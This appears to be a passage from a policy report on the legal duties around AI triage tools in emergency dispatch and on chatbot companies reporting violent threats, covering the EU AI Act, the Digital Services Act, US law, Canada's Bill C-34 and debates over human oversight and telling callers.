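Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or reverse it. Under the article, they should also be able to keep the danger of automation bias in mind. This suggests that a dispatch screen should show the model's confidence and let the dispatcher reject its advice in one step.

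Article 26 of the EU AI Act sets the duties of deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. An ambulance service must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also monitor the system, keep its automatic logs for at least six months, and tell people when the system helps make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by such a decision can ask the service to explain the system's role in it.

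Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires public bodies, and private organisations that provide public services, to assess how most high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. The assessment must cover who is likely to be affected, what harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and what the organisation will do if that harm occurs.

These duties would produce only some of the records in the table. The Act sets minimum contents for logs only for certain biometric systems, so a dispatch log might record the score but not what the dispatcher saw or did. An impact assessment is done before first use, when a service can't know the tool's recall on its own calls unless it has run a silent trial. A service can also give staff authority to override the tool without ever checking whether their overrides help.

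#### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates in the table come from *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

| System | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Emergency call classifier that reaches the market from 2 December 2027 | From the start |
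| Older classifier meant for a public authority | By 2 August 2030, or from the time of a substantial modification after 2 December 2027 |
| Older classifier not meant for a public authority | Only after a substantial modification |
| Triage software that is high-risk because it is a regulated medical device | From 2 August 2028 |

A public ambulance service that buys a classifier in November 2027 could use it for more than two and a half years before the high-risk duties apply. A private ambulance company might never have to meet them if the software stays the same. That gives companies a reason not to improve an old model, although a model that is never updated becomes less accurate as callers and their language change.

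The delay also weakens a family's position in court. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. It allows a court to order a company to disclose evidence, and to presume a defect if the company doesn't comply. A court can also presume a defect if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm. The AI Act's high-risk requirements would be the obvious rules to cite, but a family can't claim a company breached them until they apply.

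### Platforms that keep a warning to themselves

A platform's legal position depends mostly on what it knows and where it operates. The table compares the rules on telling the police about threats to life, excluding the special rules on child abuse.

| Rule | What triggers it | What the company must do | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 18 | Becoming aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime threatening someone's life or safety | Promptly tell the authorities and pass on all relevant information it has | In force |
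| US Stored Communications Act | A good-faith belief that there is an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury | Nothing, but it may disclose | In force |
| Canada's Bill C-34 | Content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person | Report to a regulator its criteria for telling the police, if it has any, and how often it told them | Before a parliamentary committee |

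Article 18 requires only a suspicion, a much lower threshold than the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI's reviewers looked for in the Tumbler Ridge account. But the duty covers only crimes, so it doesn't cover a person planning suicide in countries where suicide is not a crime. The duty applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide, and it is unsettled whether a chatbot conversation counts.

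The duty also starts only when the company becomes aware of the threat. The Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users, and Bill C-34 doesn't require companies to search for harmful content either. A company whose classifier misses a threat therefore doesn't breach Article 18. It is unclear whether a company counts as aware of a post that its software has flagged but no employee has read. A company that searches more for threats takes on more duties, which could discourage it from searching.

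American law mostly lets companies decide whether to report a threat. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026) argues that Congress should require companies to report serious threats, using the law on child exploitation as a model. Companies file a large number of poor reports under that law, which suggests that a new reporting law should also specify what a report must contain. Some states regulate how a chatbot responds to the person in danger. In California, operators of companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, including a referral to a crisis service, and injured users can sue. The California law doesn't require operators to tell the police.

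#### Canada's proposals after Tumbler Ridge

The Canadian government introduced Bill C-34, the *Safe Social Media Act* (Parliament of Canada, 2026), in June 2026, four months after the shooting. The bill requires chatbot operators to act when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to kill or seriously hurt someone. The chatbot must end the conversation and direct the user to a crisis service where they can talk to a person. If the user ignores the suggestion, these sections of the bill don't require the company to tell anyone.

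The reporting duty covers a company's criteria for telling the police, "if any," so a company without criteria can comply by reporting none. The regulator would learn how many times a company contacted the police and in what circumstances, but the company must leave the circumstances out of its public version. The public would then know about as much as it does from OpenAI's count of 200 referrals. The bill also requires social media companies to preserve some violent content for a year after removing it, but its chapter on chatbots contains no such duty, even though the conversations are the main evidence in a case like Tumbler Ridge.

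McCarthy Tétrault's *Bill C-34* (2026) puts the maximum fines under the bill at C$10 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is greater, and at C$20 million or 5% for offences. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on 5 December that the committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so the responsible minister will largely decide which amendments pass.

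Other legal changes are possible. Prime Minister Mark Carney promised in September that Parliament would address AI safety, but it was unclear whether he meant this bill or a new one (Karadeglija, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*, 2026). British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to amend the criminal law to hold AI accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change after Tumbler Ridge AI chat*, 2026). A prosecutor would have to prove a criminal case beyond reasonable doubt, which is harder than proving negligence in a civil court.

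CIPPIC, a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that AI companies should have a legal duty to report threats. Banks must report signs of money laundering, and health professionals have duties to report patients who pose a serious threat, so the clinic sees no reason to let AI companies set their own threshold for reporting. Geist (2026), a law professor, replies that making chatbot companies liable for reporting private conversations creates its own risks. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy regards reporting as a last resort and would rather regulate how companies design chatbots and assess their risks. Emily Laidlaw, another law professor, thinks a reporting law is possible but reporting every suspicion is "just not workable", according to The Canadian Press' *Why forcing AI firms to report online threats may not be simple* (2026).

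Companies also lack context. *Should AI Companies Be Compelled to Report Violent Threats?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, points out that the police knew about the attacker's mental health crises and the guns in her home, while OpenAI had only the conversation. It predicts that a legal duty to report would lead companies to send the police large numbers of ambiguous reports.

The same facts can support more reporting, because the police learn more from a violent conversation when they already worry about the person. If such conversations are 20 times as common among future attackers as among other people, a report raises the estimated risk to about 2% for someone whose history already suggests a one-in-1,000 risk, but only to about 0.002% for an ordinary user with a one-in-a-million risk. A law could let the police check reports against their own records and promptly delete those that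 match nothing. This would make a lower threshold more workable, although the police would still receive the private conversations of many innocent people.

### Whether a human really has the final say

Seattle's fire department defends its software by pointing out that dispatchers make every decision, and many services and companies defend their own tools the same way. Supporters of this arrangement believe that it keeps judgement with trained staff who can hear the caller and may notice what the software has missed.

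In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that automated systems can shift blame onto the person with the least control. She compared their operators to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, except that the operators absorb blame and protect the technology and its makers. Her examples included the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, where operators took much of the blame for failures that the systems' design had helped to cause.

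The evidence on overrides partly supports the defence. Swedish dispatchers and the child abuse hotline workers did overrule their software, so they had the final say in practice. But the Swedish dispatchers' overrides made decisions worse on average, so they did not reliably know when to overrule it.

Blaming the dispatcher for each bad outcome would lead to worse decisions. Even with the tool's help, Swedish dispatchers chose wrongly about a third of the time. If managers punished staff for following bad advice, staff might stop following good advice too. If they punished only overrides, a dispatcher who knew that a patient was lying outdoors in the cold might follow the model anyway. A service should therefore judge a decision by what the dispatcher knew when making it.

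The Copenhagen alerts show how Elish's concern could arise in dispatch. Most were false, so a dispatcher could reasonably doubt an alert and still miss a cardiac arrest. The service could instead have ordered a full response to every alert and taken responsibility for the extra ambulance trips. By leaving the choice to the dispatcher, the service avoids deciding how many false alarms it will accept, and the dispatcher has to explain each miss.

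Legal immunity can also shift blame toward dispatchers, because courts often protect policy choices, such as where to set a classifier's threshold, but allow claims about how staff handled a particular call. However, Elish's cases come from nuclear power and aviation, and neither dispatch trial studied who was blamed afterwards. This evidence suggests a risk to dispatchers but doesn't measure it.

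Humans do not have the final say on cases that staff never see. Nobody decided to ignore the 5 urgent flood messages in the unflagged pile. The officials who chose the threshold and decided whether anyone would read a sample of the unflagged messages are responsible for them. A service that relies on human judgement should be able to show that staff saw the case, had time to question the software's advice, and had information that the software lacked.

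### Whether to tell callers

People who can't choose another emergency service can't meaningfully consent to its software, but if they know about it, they can ask for the records after a mistake. In Tech Policy Lab's *TPL leaders weigh in on Seattle’s AI use in 911 calls* (2026), Franziska Roesner, who co-directs the University of Washington's security and privacy lab, said it was "not clear this is a bad thing" or a good one. Public notice gives outsiders a reason to ask for evidence that would show which it is.

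Callers can't refuse triage software, so elected officials should approve it publicly before a service uses it, which is the aim of Seattle's ordinance. A council can demand test results and attach conditions.

The main objection to a spoken notice at the start of every emergency call is that it would delay help and might confuse callers. Some might also exaggerate their symptoms to get past the software. A service can avoid most of the delay by publishing a general notice and telling callers about the software only when it has influenced a decision to send them elsewhere. Before a transfer, the dispatcher could say that a computer suggested the nurse line and that the caller should ring back if the patient gets worse. That takes a few seconds and gives callers a way to correct a mistake.

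Under European rules, emergency callers may be told that an AI is speaking to them but not that one is analysing their call. The AI Act's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cobalt, so a voice agent like the one in New Orleans would generally have to identify itself as AI unless that was obvious. The duty to tell people that a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them has been postponed.

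Callers also need notice while the records still exist. In Washington State, people usually have three years to sue over an injury. Seattle's prompts became public after about two and a half years, so the first callers they affected had roughly six months left. If the city had kept its logs only for the six months that the AI Act requires, the records of those first calls would have been gone for about two years by then.
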